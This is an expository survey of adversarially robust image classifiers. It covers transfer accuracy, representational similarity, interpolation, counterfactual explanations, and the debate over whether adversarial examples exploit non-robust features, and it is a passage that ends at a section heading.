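The best limit varied greatly between tasks. These are the results for a ResNet-50 with fixed weights on eight of the datasets:

| Dataset | Standard | Best robust network, with its ε | Robust network with ε = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 79.61% | 94.77% (3) | 94.77% |
| CIFAR-100 | 57.94% | 79.43% (3) | 79.43% |
| Aircraft models | 37.27% | 41.83% (1) | 39.32% |
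| Caltech-101 (varied objects) | 88.95% | 91.07% (1) | 87.43% |
| Car models | 44.52% | 47.28% (0.5) | 40.34% |
| Bird species | 48.35% | 49.19% (0.1) | 37.10% |
| Pet breeds | 90.92% | 91.27% (0.03) | 82.54% |
| Flower species | 91.28% | 91.26% (0.1) | 86.49% |

Each figure in the third column is the best of nine, so differences of less than a point may be due to chance. Salman and colleagues avoided this problem in their main comparison by choosing the limit on one set of training runs and measuring accuracy on another.

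With a perturbation limit of 3, which Engstrom and colleagues used for inversion, the ResNet-50 did worse than the standard network on nine of the 12 datasets. Most of the other gains came from much smaller limits. At 0.1, a perturbation changes a typical pixel value by less than a tenth of one brightness step. It is therefore doubtful that the human-like features that make robust networks' representations invertible also explain why these networks transfer well.

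Training with an attack limit of just 0.01 raised the widest network's accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 79.81% to 89.90% and improved its results on 11 of the 12 datasets, but it lowered ResNet-18's accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 75.91% to 74.33%. These results are especially hard to attribute to robustness, because such a weak attack should hardly alter what a network learns. Some other difference in training may have contributed to the widest network's gain.

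Salman and colleagues suggest that accuracy and robustness each help transfer separately, even though raising one tends to lower the other. To check this, they trained six other network designs with the same limit of 3. Among these networks, ImageNet accuracy predicted fine-tuned CIFAR-10 accuracy with an $R^2$ of 0.97, compared with 0.79 among the standard versions.

One proposed explanation for why the best limit varies is that datasets differ in how fine their relevant details are. Two species of sparrow may differ only in small markings, whereas a truck and a frog differ far more. In an extreme case, a single pixel might determine the class, with the value 0 for one class and 0.5 for the other. A standard network's features could separate the classes perfectly, but a network trained to ignore any change of length up to 3 would tend to discard the difference.

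Salman and colleagues enlarged the tiny CIFAR images about eightfold in width and height before feeding them to the networks. Each original pixel then covers about 64 pixels, which makes any difference between two images about eight times as long in the ℓ2 norm. If this is why large limits suit CIFAR, they should also suit the other datasets once their images are shrunk to 32 by 32 pixels and enlarged again. The results matched this prediction. On the original pet photographs, raising the limit from 0 to 1 lowered the ResNet-50's accuracy from 90.92% to 87.84%. On the shrunken and enlarged versions, it raised accuracy from 53.98% to 70.16%.

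Salman and colleagues don't consider this conclusive. Shrinking and enlarging an image blurs it, and standard networks trained on sharp photographs may perform poorly on blurry ones. The large gains on CIFAR could therefore show that robust features tolerate blur, rather than that they are better in general.

Other research has mostly supported the basic finding but narrowed its scope. *Adversarially-Trained Deep Nets Transfer Better* (2020), a concurrent study, reached similar conclusions about accuracy on new tasks. Keeping the robustness as well is a different goal. *Robust Fine-Tuning from Non-Robust Pretrained Models* (2025) reports that when developers used adversarial training to adapt a standard network to a new task, clean accuracy could drop by up to 14% compared with ordinary fine-tuning, even at an ℓ∞ limit of 1/255. At larger limits, clean accuracy sometimes fell below 5%.

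Adversarial training on the original task might make this unnecessary. *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (2026) studies a simplified setting in which a network learns each new task from examples in its input, without changing its weights. It proves that adversarial training beforehand makes the network optimally robust on tasks it has not seen, which standard training can't achieve even with unlimited data. It also proves that the loss of clean accuracy can persist with unlimited data. The proof covers linear transformers and Gaussian data, so it provides little direct evidence about photographs.

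### Do robust networks learn the same features?

The universality hypothesis holds that networks trained on the same task learn much the same features, whatever their design. If it were true, researchers could study one network closely and apply what they learned to others. *If you've trained one you've trained them all* (Jones, Springer and colleagues, 2022) found that standard networks are less alike than earlier measurements suggested, but that networks of different designs become more alike as their robustness increases.

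They measured similarity with linear centred kernel alignment (CKA). To compare two networks, researchers run the same $N$ images through both and record the representations in two matrices, $A$ and $B$, with one row per image and one column per coordinate. They subtract each column's mean and compute

$$\mathrm{CKA}(A,B) = \frac{\|B^{\mathsf T}A\|_F^2}{\|A^{\mathsf T}A\|_F\,\|B^{\mathsf T}B\|_F}$$

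where $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The numerator measures how strongly the coordinates of one network vary together with those of the other, and the denominator scales the result to run from 0 to 1. If each network had just one coordinate, CKA would be the square of their correlation.

Correlation can mislead here, as Haydn Jones explains in *a better index of similarity*. Suppose one network has a neuron that detects cats' ears and another has one that detects cats' tails. If every cat in the test images shows both, the two neurons always fire together and CKA is 1, although they detect different things.

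Inversion separates features that usually appear together, such as a cat's ears and tail. Suppose one network detects the ears and another detects the tail. Jones and colleagues would start with a picture of a toucan and change it until the first network's representation of it matched that of a cat. The search adds only what that network responds to, so the result is a toucan with cat's ears, which does not activate the second network's tail detector. Repeating this with many pairs of images gives a test set that contains one network's features and few of the others that usually accompany them.

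CKA averaged 0.67 across pairs of nine network designs on ordinary ImageNet photographs, but was much lower on inverted images. As a network became more robust, it became more similar to every other network, including non-robust ones. *Measuring Representational Robustness of Neural Networks Through Shared Invariances* (Nanda, Speicher and colleagues, 2022) independently proposed essentially the same measure. After adversarial training on CIFAR-10, two ResNets and two VGG networks shared many more of the input changes they ignore.

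Jones and colleagues concluded that robustness constrains networks so tightly that different designs learn similar features. Klabunde, Caspari and Lemmerich (2025) tested this conclusion in *Revisiting the Relation Between Robustness and Universality*, using three additional similarity measures and two additional datasets, CIFAR-10 and a 100-class subset of ImageNet. One of the new measures compares each image's ten nearest neighbours in the two representations, which picks up local differences that CKA can miss.

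On full ImageNet, all four similarity measures rose with robustness. On the other two datasets, only the nearest-neighbour measure did so for ordinary images. With inverted images, similarity rose on all three datasets. The choice of measure therefore doesn't explain the original result, but the choice of dataset matters.

More surprisingly, the networks' predictions on ordinary photographs agreed less often as robustness increased, although converging networks should increasingly give the same answers. Lower accuracy probably explains some of this, since two networks can be wrong in different ways. However, Klabunde and colleagues found that highly robust networks disagreed much more often than the small differences in their accuracy required. Their representations were not much less similar for the images on which they disagreed, and on three of the four measures they were slightly more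 similar.

The final layer remained a possible cause of the disagreement, so Klabunde and colleagues replaced it in the most robust ImageNet networks, training a new one on each fixed representation, and compared the predictions again. The networks now agreed more than either the original robust networks or standard ones did, although replacing the layer reduced accuracy and robustness somewhat. The researchers suggest that a network's earlier layers settle first, leaving the final layer too little time to adapt to the finished representation.

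Interpretability findings about how one robust network builds its representation may therefore well apply to others, though findings about how it reaches a decision may not. Klabunde and colleagues also point out that making networks even more robust would further lower their accuracy and might leave researchers studying networks unlike the ones people use.

Even a perfect CKA score doesn't mean that individual coordinates match, because CKA ignores rotations. Suppose that one network has coordinates $s$ for stripes and $r$ for red limbs, while a second network has coordinates $(s+r)/\sqrt{2}$ and $(s-r)/\sqrt{2}$. The two representations contain the same information, and their CKA is exactly 1. Yet maximising the second network's first coordinate would produce an animal with both stripes and red limbs, so feature labels from the first network would be wrong for the second.

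## Smooth interpolation between images

Interpolating between two images means producing a series of images that leads from one to the other. Engstrom and colleagues did this by blending the two images' representations and inverting the blends. Tsipras and colleagues had earlier found a simpler way. Both methods produce results that look like those of generative models, but neither uses one. "Interpolation" covers several procedures, and an interpolation can be smooth in one sense but not in another.

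### Four ways from one image to another

In each formula below, $t$ runs from 0 at the first image to 1 at the last. A cross-fade mixes two photographs pixel by pixel:

$$x_t = (1-t)\,x_1 + t\,x_2$$

Tsipras and colleagues also drew a straight line between two images, but the second was an altered version of the first. With $\delta$ for the perturbation that PGD finds at a limit far above the one used in training, the line is

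$$x_t = (1-t)\,x + t\,(x+\delta) = x + t\,\delta$$

Engstrom and colleagues instead drew the line between two representations and searched for an image to match each point on it:

$$x_t = \arg\min_{x'} \big\|(1-t)\,R(x_1) + t\,R(x_2) - R(x')\big\|_2$$

A generative model offers another route. The generator $g$ of a GAN turns a list of numbers $z$, called a latent code, into an image, so a line between two codes gives a series of images:

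$$x_t = g\big((1-t)\,z_1 + t\,z_2\big)$$

A cross-fade looks like a double exposure because the outlines in both photographs stay where they are and only their strength changes. The line to an adversarial example also fades things in and out, but it starts and ends with nearly the same layout. Here are two invented rows of eight pixels:

| | Cross-fade | Line to an adversarial example |
|---|---|---|
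| First image | 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 |
| Last image | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 1, 0.6, 1, 0.6, 1, 1 |
| Halfway | 0, 0, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 1, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 1, 0.8, 1, 0.8, 1, 1 |

Halfway through the cross-fade, the row has two edges at half strength, like an implausible picture of two overlapping animals. The other row still has its one edge at full strength, plus some faint stripes, so it is more like a picture of a faintly striped animal, which is plausible.

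PGD keeps the original image's layout because it starts from that image and can change it only by a limited amount. On Restricted ImageNet, the limit was an ℓ2 distance of 40, whereas two photographs whose pixel values typically differ by 0.3 are about 116 apart. But linear interpolation between pixel values can't gradually turn a head or lengthen a snout. If $\delta$ moves an outline, the halfway image shows both the old outline and the new one.

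Interpolating between robust representations avoids this ghosting, even for two unrelated photographs. When Engstrom and colleagues started their searches from the cross-fade, the results with a standard network stayed visibly close to it, as one would expect if tiny changes to an image can match almost any representation. Some networks are exactly invertible by design but still give meaningless pictures when their representations are blended, so invertibility alone is not enough. GANs interpolate only between images that the generator can produce, and their reconstructions of other photographs can differ noticeably from the originals.

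### What "smooth" could mean

Smoothness in the sense of small pixel steps can't distinguish robust networks from standard ones, because every straight line in pixel space has it, including a cross-fade and a line that only adds noise. Inverting interpolated representations doesn't guarantee this smoothness, because each image comes from its own search, and neighbouring searches could produce quite different images.

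Smoothness could also mean that the class probabilities change steadily. This is a demanding requirement, because probabilities can change unevenly even when logits change evenly. If the gap between two logits falls evenly from 5 to −5 along the line, the probability of the original class drops from 99% to 1%, but almost half of the drop happens in the middle fifth of the line. Tsipras and colleagues showed pictures without giving probabilities. Augustin, Meinke and Hein (2020), in *Adversarial Robustness on In- and Out-Distribution Improves Explainability*, measured something close to this. Around CIFAR-10 test images, their robust networks' average confidence in the correct class declined gradually as the attack's limit grew. With a standard network, a targeted attack produced very high confidence in the wrong class almost at once. But each limit involved a new attack, so the measurements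 don't follow a single line.

The original figures illustrate a third sense of smoothness, in which every intermediate image looks plausible. Tsipras and colleagues showed a few examples they had chosen, while Engstrom and colleagues also showed randomly selected pairs, which are better evidence. Neither group asked viewers to rate the images.

Films provide a more objective test because the true intermediate images exist. *Brain-like representational straightening of natural movies in robust feedforward neural networks* (Toosi and Issa, 2023) found that the representations of successive film frames follow a straighter path in networks that are robust to noise in the input. If the path were perfectly straight and the film moved along it at a constant rate, the midpoint between two frames' representations would be the representation of the frame halfway between them. Toosi and Issa could generate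 intervening frames by blending the representations of two frames and inverting the result, although the networks had not been trained on those sequences.

### The likeness to GANs

Tsipras and colleagues thought their interpolations resembled those of GANs for a reason. Both kinds of training solve a saddle-point problem, in which one side minimises a quantity that the other maximises, and they conjectured that this shared structure causes the likeness. In a GAN, a discriminator $D$ estimates the probability that an image is real, and the generator tries to fool it:

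$$\min_g \max_D \; \mathbb{E}_x[\log D(x)] + \mathbb{E}_z[\log(1-D(g(z)))]$$

*Generative Adversarial Networks as Variational Training of Energy Based Models* (2016) describes a procedure in which an inner loop trains the discriminator until it converges, and an outer loop then updates the generator by one step. At equilibrium, the generated images have the same distribution as the real ones.

Adversarial training has no such guarantee. Its attacker is a short search that starts afresh for each image, rather than a network that learns to make pictures, and it succeeds by raising the loss, whether or not the result looks real. The interpolations are also produced differently, since a GAN's intermediate images come from the generator, which corresponds to the attacker, whereas a robust network's are made using the classifier, which corresponds to the defender.

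Nobody seems to have tested the conjecture directly, and other evidence suggests that a saddle point isn't necessary. Tsipras and colleagues mention that variational autoencoders, which are generative models trained without an adversary, can also interpolate between classes. They also cite Ross and Doshi-Velez, who trained classifiers with a penalty on the input gradient instead of an attack. For handwritten digits and characters, targeted adversarial examples against those classifiers also resembled the target class.

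Later researchers found a different connection, through energy-based models. These give each image a number, called its energy, which is lower for images with higher probability under the model. *Towards Understanding the Generative Capability of Adversarially Robust Classifiers* uses this approach to explain the generated images. *Your Classifier Can Do More* (2025) reports that adversarial examples usually have high energy, but that adversarial training lowers their energy to near that of unaltered images. This would explain, without invoking saddle points, why following a robust classifier's gradients leads to plausible pictures.

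*An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning* (2026) gives the closest formal parallel. An energy-based model can learn by lowering the energy of real images and raising the energy of generated ones. This training has the structure of a GAN, with the energy as the discriminator. But the adversary is a trained generator rather than PGD perturbing labelled photographs.

### Changes that explain a decision

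A counterfactual explanation describes a small, meaningful change to an input that would have changed the decision. For a refused loan, it might be a higher income. For an X-ray, it would be a similar X-ray that gets a different diagnosis. Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell proposed in 2017 to find such an input by minimising

$$L(\theta, x', k) + \lambda\, d(x, x')$$

where $k$ is the desired class and $d$ measures the distance from the original. A targeted adversarial example solves the same problem. This causes little trouble when the input is a few numbers such as age and income. With images and a standard network, however, the search returns faint noise, which changes the decision but tells a person nothing.

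Augustin and colleagues therefore used robust networks. Like Santurkar and colleagues in their image translation, they started from a photograph and raised the probability of the desired class, but they capped the ℓ2 length of the change. On CIFAR-10, this added pointed ears for cats, wheels for trucks and antlers for deer. Class features appeared at a length of only 1, which changes a typical pixel value by less than five brightness steps. On Restricted ImageNet, misaligned features often showed that the images were synthetic.

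Adversarially trained networks can also be confident about pictures that contain none of their classes, so high confidence doesn't guarantee that a counterfactual shows the desired class. To fix this, Augustin and colleagues added unrelated images to the training, attacked them too, and trained the network to give every class the same probability on them. With an ℓ2 limit of 0.25 on the CIFAR-10 images, the average top probability for unrelated images fell from 55.2% to 33.9%. Clean accuracy fell from 94.0% to 93.5%, but robust accuracy at a limit of 0.5 rose from 65.0% to 70.5%. When they altered unrelated images to look like a class, the new network usually became confident only after recognisable features had appeared.

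On ImageNet, an ℓ2 budget tends to spread changes over the whole picture, including the background. Boreiko, Augustin and colleagues (2022), in *Sparse Visual Counterfactual Explanations in Image Space*, replaced it with an ℓ1.5 budget. For a roughly linear objective with derivative $w_i$ at pixel value $i$, the best change under an ℓp budget is proportional to

$$|w_i|^{1/(p-1)}$$

unless the value reaches black or white. A derivative ten times as large therefore earns a change ten times as large under ℓ2, but 100 times as large under ℓ1.5. As $p$ approaches 1, nearly the whole budget goes to a few pixels, which take on unnatural colours.

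Boreiko and colleagues then asked 18 machine-learning researchers to judge counterfactuals for 94 images. These are the shares of positive answers:

| | ℓ1 | ℓ1.5 | ℓ2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looks realistic | 23.5% | 38.2% | 33.8% |
| Adds meaningful features of the class | 37.5% | 63.1% | 64.0% |
| Changes are subtle but understandable | 34.7% | 49.1% | 41.5% |

Even with the best budget, the image was judged realistic in fewer than half of the answers. Some of the requested changes, such as turning a paddle into a bearskin hat, were impossible within the budget.

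Changing a single feature can also alter thousands of pixels, as dyeing someone's hair does. *Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers* (2025) therefore proposes limiting the number of changes in an interpretable latent space rather than in pixels.

Counterfactuals can reveal mistakes that nobody thought to look for. When Boreiko and colleagues used a robust network to turn other objects into Granny Smith apples, text-like marks kept appearing. They found watermarks on 90 of the 1,300 training images for that class, 53 of them from the same photo agency. Adding the agency's watermark to test images reduced the robust network's precision for the class, the share of "Granny Smith" predictions that were correct, from 61.1% to 43.8%. A standard ResNet-50 had the same flaw, and its precision fell further, from 90.3% to 53.2%. Turning a coral reef into a tiger shark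 produced a shark, but turning it into a white shark produced a grid, because many training photographs of white sharks show parts of a diver's cage.

### Shortest paths through robust features

The watermark test was needed because a robust network's counterfactual doesn't directly explain a standard network. *Counterfactual Explanations on Robust Perceptual Geodesics* presents a way to produce counterfactuals for standard classifiers. A geodesic is a shortest path in a given geometry, such as a great-circle route on a globe. Here the path runs through the latent space of StyleGAN2, a GAN that makes detailed images, and an adversarially trained ResNet-50 supplies the distances. For a path of latent codes $z_0,\dots,z_T$, the method minimises

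$$E = \frac{T}{2}\sum_{i=0}^{T-1}\sum_k w_k\,\big\|h_k(g(z_{i+1})) - h_k(g(z_i))\big\|_2^2$$

where $h_k$ is the list of activations in layer $k$ of the robust network and $w_k$ is one divided by their number. Squaring the distances favours even steps. Covering a distance of 10 in two steps of 5 gives a sum of 50, while steps of 9 and 1 give 82. The search has three stages:

1. Encode the photograph as $z_0$ and a real image of the desired class as $z_T$, and join them with a straight line of codes.
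2. Hold both ends fixed and adjust the codes between them for 200 steps to reduce $E$.
3. Release the far end and spend 300 steps reducing $E$ plus λ times the classifier's loss for the desired class. Every 50 steps, multiply λ by five and move the far end to the point nearest the photograph that the classifier already assigns to that class.

In the paper's examples, straight lines through latent space pass through warped or ambiguous faces. Paths based on pixel distances produce incoherent blends, and those based on a standard ResNet-50 still show fading and sudden changes of class. Paths based on a robust network look smooth. The paper again offers only illustrations, without viewers' ratings. *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* (2026) sets a better standard by showing every attempt on 16 randomly chosen faces, including the failures.

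The geodesics paper measures smoothness with LPIPS, for which lower values mean more similar images. Neighbouring images differed by 0.07 on average along the robust path and by 0.51 along a straight latent line with the same ends. The 0.51 is puzzling because the paper elsewhere reports an average distance of 0.24 between a photograph and its counterfactual, so neighbouring images on the straight line would differ about twice as much as its two ends.

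Another comparison, on animal faces, separates the effect of the path from that of robustness. The simpler method follows the classifier's gradient through latent space with no measure of distance at all. Lower is better in every column:

| | FID | FID, robust version | LPIPS | LPIPS, robust version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple method, standard classifier | 25.4 | 39.7 | 0.89 | 0.71 |
| Simple method, robust classifier | 13.2 | 16.6 | 0.41 | 0.32 |
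| Robust geodesic, standard classifier | 8.5 | 9.4 | 0.23 | 0.19 |

Making the classifier robust gives about three-quarters of the total improvement on every measure, but the result explains the robust classifier rather than the original one. The robust versions of the measures may favour a method built on robust features, but the ordinary versions give the same ranking.

An older method called REVISE, which penalises pixel distance, changed the classifier's decision slightly more often than the geodesic method (98% against 95%) and with smaller ℓ2 changes to the pixels (0.73 against 1.14). The paper dismisses REVISE's results as adversarial examples because they don't show a meaningful change, yet those small changes do alter the standard classifier's decision. The geodesic method starts from a real image of the desired class and uses a second network to determine which changes count as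 small. If a standard classifier distinguished cats from dogs by a faint texture, the path could still show the ears and muzzle changing shape, and a viewer would wrongly conclude that the classifier relied on them. Similarly, Boreiko and colleagues avoided generative models because they wanted the pictures to show the classifier's behaviour without the influence of another model.

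## The explanation from robust and non-robust features

One explanation covers the readable gradients, the large perturbations and the invertible representations together. It starts from the patterns that a network uses to tell classes apart:

1. Image datasets contain patterns that predict the label but that people don't notice or use.
2. Standard training leads a network to use these patterns, because anything that improves accuracy lowers the loss.
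3. A small perturbation can reverse many of these patterns, so adversarial training stops the network from relying on them.
4. The patterns that remain are closer to the ones people use.
5. The input gradient shows which pixels those patterns depend on, so it becomes readable.

Tsipras and colleagues sketched this argument in 2018. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) turned it into a theory with definitions and experiments. There is good evidence that standard networks use fragile patterns and that adversarial training discourages their use, but much weaker evidence that robust patterns are the ones humans use.

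### Many weak signals against one strong one

Tsipras and colleagues proved that accuracy and robustness can conflict by inventing a simple kind of data. The label $y$ is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and each input is a list of $d+1$ numbers:

$$x_1 = \begin{cases} +y & \text{with probability } p\\ -y & \text{with probability } 1-p\end{cases} \qquad\quad x_2,\dots,x_{d+1}\sim\mathcal{N}(\eta y,\,1)$$

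With $d=900$, $\eta=0.1$ and $p=0.95$, the first number is a strong signal whose sign matches the label 95% of the time. Each of the other 900 is a weak signal. Its mean is shifted towards the label by only 0.1 and its standard deviation is 1, so its sign matches the label just 54% of the time.

The average of the weak numbers predicts the label far better than any one of them does. It is still shifted towards the label by 0.1, but its standard deviation falls to $1/\sqrt{900}$, or about 0.033, so it is typically three standard deviations on the correct side of zero.

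An attacker who can change every number by up to $\varepsilon=0.2$ can shift each weak number by 0.2 against the label, which moves their average from 0.1 on the correct side to 0.1 on the wrong side. The same shift only reduces the strong number from 1 to 0.8, so its sign doesn't change.

| Classifier uses | Accuracy on unaltered data | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| One weak number | 54.0% | 46.0% |
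| The average of all 900 weak numbers | 99.9% | 0.1% |
| The strong number | 95% | 95% |

Could a cleverer classifier combine the two signals and do well on both measures? The theorem rules this out. If a classifier's error on unaltered data is at most $\delta$, then its robust accuracy against an ℓ∞ attacker with $\varepsilon\ge 2\eta$ is at most

$$\frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta$$

With $p=0.95$, the bound is $19\delta$, so a classifier with 99% clean accuracy has at most 19% robust accuracy. At 96% clean accuracy, the bound rises to 76%.

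The factor of 19 comes from inputs on which the two signals indicate different labels. Suppose the strong number is +1 but the weak numbers indicate −1. In unaltered data this almost always means the label is −1 and the strong number is wrong, which happens to 5% of the inputs with that label. An accurate classifier must therefore predict −1. The attacker can produce the same combination from 95% of the inputs whose label is +1, and the classifier then gets those wrong. More training data wouldn't help, because the conflict is a property of the data distribution.

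Tsipras and colleagues also proved that when the weak signals are slightly stronger (η of at least 0.133 for $d$ = 900), the training method determines which signal a linear classifier uses. Standard training gives over 99% clean accuracy and under 1% robust accuracy, while adversarial training gives 95% for both. They found a similar pattern in linear classifiers that distinguish handwritten 5s from 7s. The standard classifier gave some weight even to pixels that barely correlate with the label, whereas the robust one gave none to pixels below a certain correlation.

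This example also shows how adversarial training could clean up a gradient. The averaging classifier's gradient is spread evenly over 900 numbers, while the robust classifier's is concentrated on one. But the mathematics doesn't guarantee that this number is the signal a person would notice.

### Definitions of useful and robust features

Ilyas and colleagues define a feature as any function $f$ that turns an image into a number, such as a measure of how furry the picture looks. They scale each feature to have mean zero and variance one over the data. With two classes labelled +1 and −1, a feature is ρ-useful if it correlates with the label:

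$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[\,y\,f(x)\,\big]\ge\rho,\qquad \rho>0$$

It is γ-robustly useful if the correlation survives the worst permitted perturbation:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\min_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} y\,f(x+\delta)\Big]\ge\gamma,\qquad \gamma>0$$

A useful, non-robust feature meets the first condition but not the second for any γ ≥ 0. In the example above, the strong number has a usefulness of 0.90, which falls to 0.70 under attack. The scaled average of the weak numbers starts higher, at 0.95, but falls to −0.95.

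Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, objected that the definition is empty because every dataset has non-robust features in this sense. Suppose a corner pixel is black in every picture. Adding 1,000 times that pixel's value to a robust feature gives a new feature that agrees with the old one on all real images, but an attacker can reverse it by brightening the corner slightly. The added term carries no information about the data. Ilyas and colleagues accept that their definition allows such constructions, but rely on experiments that these artificial features couldn't explain, since a network that had learned only about the corner pixel would be useless on ordinary pictures.

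### Learning from images with the wrong labels

The most striking of those experiments tests whether fragile patterns alone can teach a network to classify ordinary images:

1. Train a standard network on CIFAR-10.
2. Choose a target class for each training image, either at random or by always taking the next class in the list, so that every cat gets the target "deer".
3. Use PGD to alter the image within an ℓ2 limit of 0.5 until the network assigns it to the target class.
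4. Label the altered image with the target class. To a person, it still shows a cat, and the label "deer" looks like a mistake.
5. Train a new network on these images in the standard way, and test it on ordinary, correctly labelled ones.

Ilyas and colleagues did the same on Restricted ImageNet with a limit of 3:

| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
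| Altered images, random targets | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered images, next class as target | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The last row is the most surprising because a network that learned what the pictures visibly show would call every test cat a deer and score close to zero. The new network could do better only by learning from the perturbations, so the perturbations must contain patterns that also distinguish deer in ordinary photographs.

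The result for random targets is less clear-cut. PGD might add a faint trace of a robust feature, such as the target class's usual colour. With random targets, nothing in the visible picture consistently contradicts this trace, so a new network can learn from it. Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, measured the effect with a linear classifier that could use only ten provably robust features. After training on the CIFAR-10 images with random targets, it reached 23.5% on ordinary test images, well above the 10% expected from guessing. After training on the images whose target was the next class, it reached only 6.8%. Leakage therefore explains part of the 63.3% accuracy with random targets, but Goh found no sign that it contributed to the 43.7% with next-class targets.

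*Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data* raises another objection, that the new network merely copies the old one through the labels, a process known as distillation. Ilyas and colleagues replied that the experiment also works when the two networks have different designs, so the new one can't be recovering the old one's weights. The old network must instead be passing on information about features, as their theory holds. They also compared five designs and found that the ones that learned more from the altered images were more easily fooled by adversarial examples made for the original network. This fits the idea that adversarial examples transfer between networks because they use the same fragile patterns.

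Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) argued in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* that if these patterns are genuine features, they should be useful however a network learns. They made one set of images that kept only the features of a standard classifier and another that kept only those of a robust one. They then trained networks on each set in four ways, which were classifying the images, matching different versions of the same image, filling in hidden patches and removing noise. For each network, they trained a linear classifier on its representation and divided the classifier's accuracy by the accuracy the same method achieved with the original images.

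On CIFAR-10, the lowest of the four ratios was 0.79 for robust features and 0.31 for non-robust ones. On Tiny-ImageNet, a 200-class dataset, the ratio for non-robust features was 0.65 with ordinary classification but 0.14 with noise removal. Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts tied to one method of training.

This is a good reason not to treat the fragile patterns as hidden equivalents of ears and wheels. It weakens the explanation of readable gradients less, because that explanation requires only that standard classifiers use such patterns. A shortcut that helps in just one kind of training can still make the gradients of a network trained that way look noisy.

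### Adversarial examples that contain no useful pattern

Nakkiran built a counterexample to the idea that every adversarial example works by changing a predictive pattern. If that idea were right, training on mislabelled adversarial examples should always teach a network something about the true classes. Nakkiran's attack lowered one network's loss for the target class while also lowering ten similar networks' average loss for the correct class, so it favoured changes that exploited weaknesses only the first network had.

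With an ℓ∞ limit of 8/255, this attack fooled the first network 98.6% of the time, but only 0.8% of its examples fooled a newly trained network in the intended way, compared with 52.1% of ordinary PGD examples. When Nakkiran repeated the mislabelling experiment with the new examples, the resulting network scored only 2.5% on correctly labelled test images. It had learned to give the visible content the wrong names, such as "deer" for cats, and did so on 75.9% of the test set.

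Nakkiran also showed that a network can be fragile even when the data contain no fragile pattern. Each image was either almost all black or almost all white, with pixel values near −1 or +1 and slight noise, and 10% of the labels were wrong. A simple classifier could separate black from white under perturbations of up to 0.9. But when a ResNet was trained until it had memorised nearly all of the 10,000 labels, including the wrong ones, a perturbation of 0.01 could fool it on almost every test image. Stopping training after one pass through the data gave a robust network, so the fragility came from memorising the errors.

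Ilyas and colleagues answered that they had never claimed that non-robust features cause every adversarial example. The dispute therefore became one about proportions, which Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, tried to measure. They trained four more copies of a network from different random starting weights and checked how much each adversarial example changed the copies' average prediction. A large change suggests that the example alters a pattern that all the networks use. If the change is less than a tenth of the typical difference between real images of the two classes, the example is probably a "bug" of one network. These are the shares of such bugs among successful attacks on CIFAR-10:

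| ℓ∞ limit of the attack | 1/255 | 3/255 | 5/255 | 8/255 | 16/255 | 32/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard network | 64.3% | 39.6% | 14.5% | 0.2% | – | – |
| Adversarially trained network | – | – | 42.8% | 36.6% | 24.5% | 3.5% |

Bugs are common when the attacker can make only tiny changes, but at the usual limit of 8/255 nearly every successful attack on the standard network alters a shared pattern. The cut-off of a tenth is arbitrary, and Crawford and colleagues regard the two kinds as ends of a continuum, but another test supports the distinction. When they applied small random crops, rotations and colour changes, about 95% of ordinary PGD examples kept their wrong label, while about 86% of examples made with Nakkiran's method went back to the correct one.

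Adversarial training makes bugs harder to find and raises the average ℓ2 change needed to alter a shared pattern from 0.38 to 1.61. Crawford and colleagues compared it with sharpness-aware minimisation, which trains a network to tolerate small changes to its weights. That method greatly reduced bugs but left the average at 0.38, so removing bugs and learning more robust features are separate effects. According to the explanation from features, only the second makes gradients readable. Comparing standard and adversarially trained networks can't test this, because adversarial training has both effects.

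### Filtering the data instead of changing the training

If the fragile patterns are the problem, removing them from the images should make adversarial training unnecessary. Ilyas and colleagues tried this by building a "robustified" version of CIFAR-10:

1. Adversarially train a network with an ℓ2 limit of 0.5.
2. For each training image, pick another training image at random as a starting point.
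3. Invert the first image's representation in the robust network, beginning the search from the other image.
4. Give the result the first image's label, and train a new network on the finished set in the standard way.

The starting image was chosen without regard to the label, so any fragile patterns left over from it shouldn't predict the class. For comparison, they built a second set in the same way from a standard network's representation:

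| Training set and method | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, ε = 0.25 | Robust accuracy, ε = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original images, standard training | 95.25% | 4.49% | 0.0% |
| Original images, adversarial training | 90.83% | 82.48% | 70.90% |
| Robustified images, standard training | 85.40% | 48.20% | 21.85% |
| Images built from a standard network, standard training | 87.68% | 0.82% | 0.0% |

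Changing only the images made a standardly trained network considerably more robust, so the data clearly matter, but most of the robustness at the larger limit was lost. The result looks worse against stronger or different attacks. Li and colleagues measured 18.9% accuracy under AutoAttack at an ℓ2 limit of 0.5, and almost no robustness when networks learned from robustified images without labels. Crawford and colleagues measured 42.2% accuracy at an ℓ∞ limit of 3/255 but 2.0% at 8/255, where an adversarially trained network reached 61.6%.

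Li and colleagues take the gap as a sign that the data are not the only source of fragility. Crawford and colleagues found that most successful attacks on the new network at 8/255 altered shared patterns, not bugs. When they inverted its representation, the images stayed close to their starting points, as they do with a standard network. The new network used features that make no sense to people, although it was trained only on images built from a robust network's features.

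Robust features may themselves be made up of many fragile ones. A picture with a clear ear, for example, also contains the fine texture along the ear's edge, and a new network can use that texture. If so, nobody can sort the patterns in a dataset cleanly into robust and non-robust. Which patterns a network uses depends on how it is trained, and adversarial training discourages reliance on fragile ones throughout the process.

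### Features that overlap inside the network

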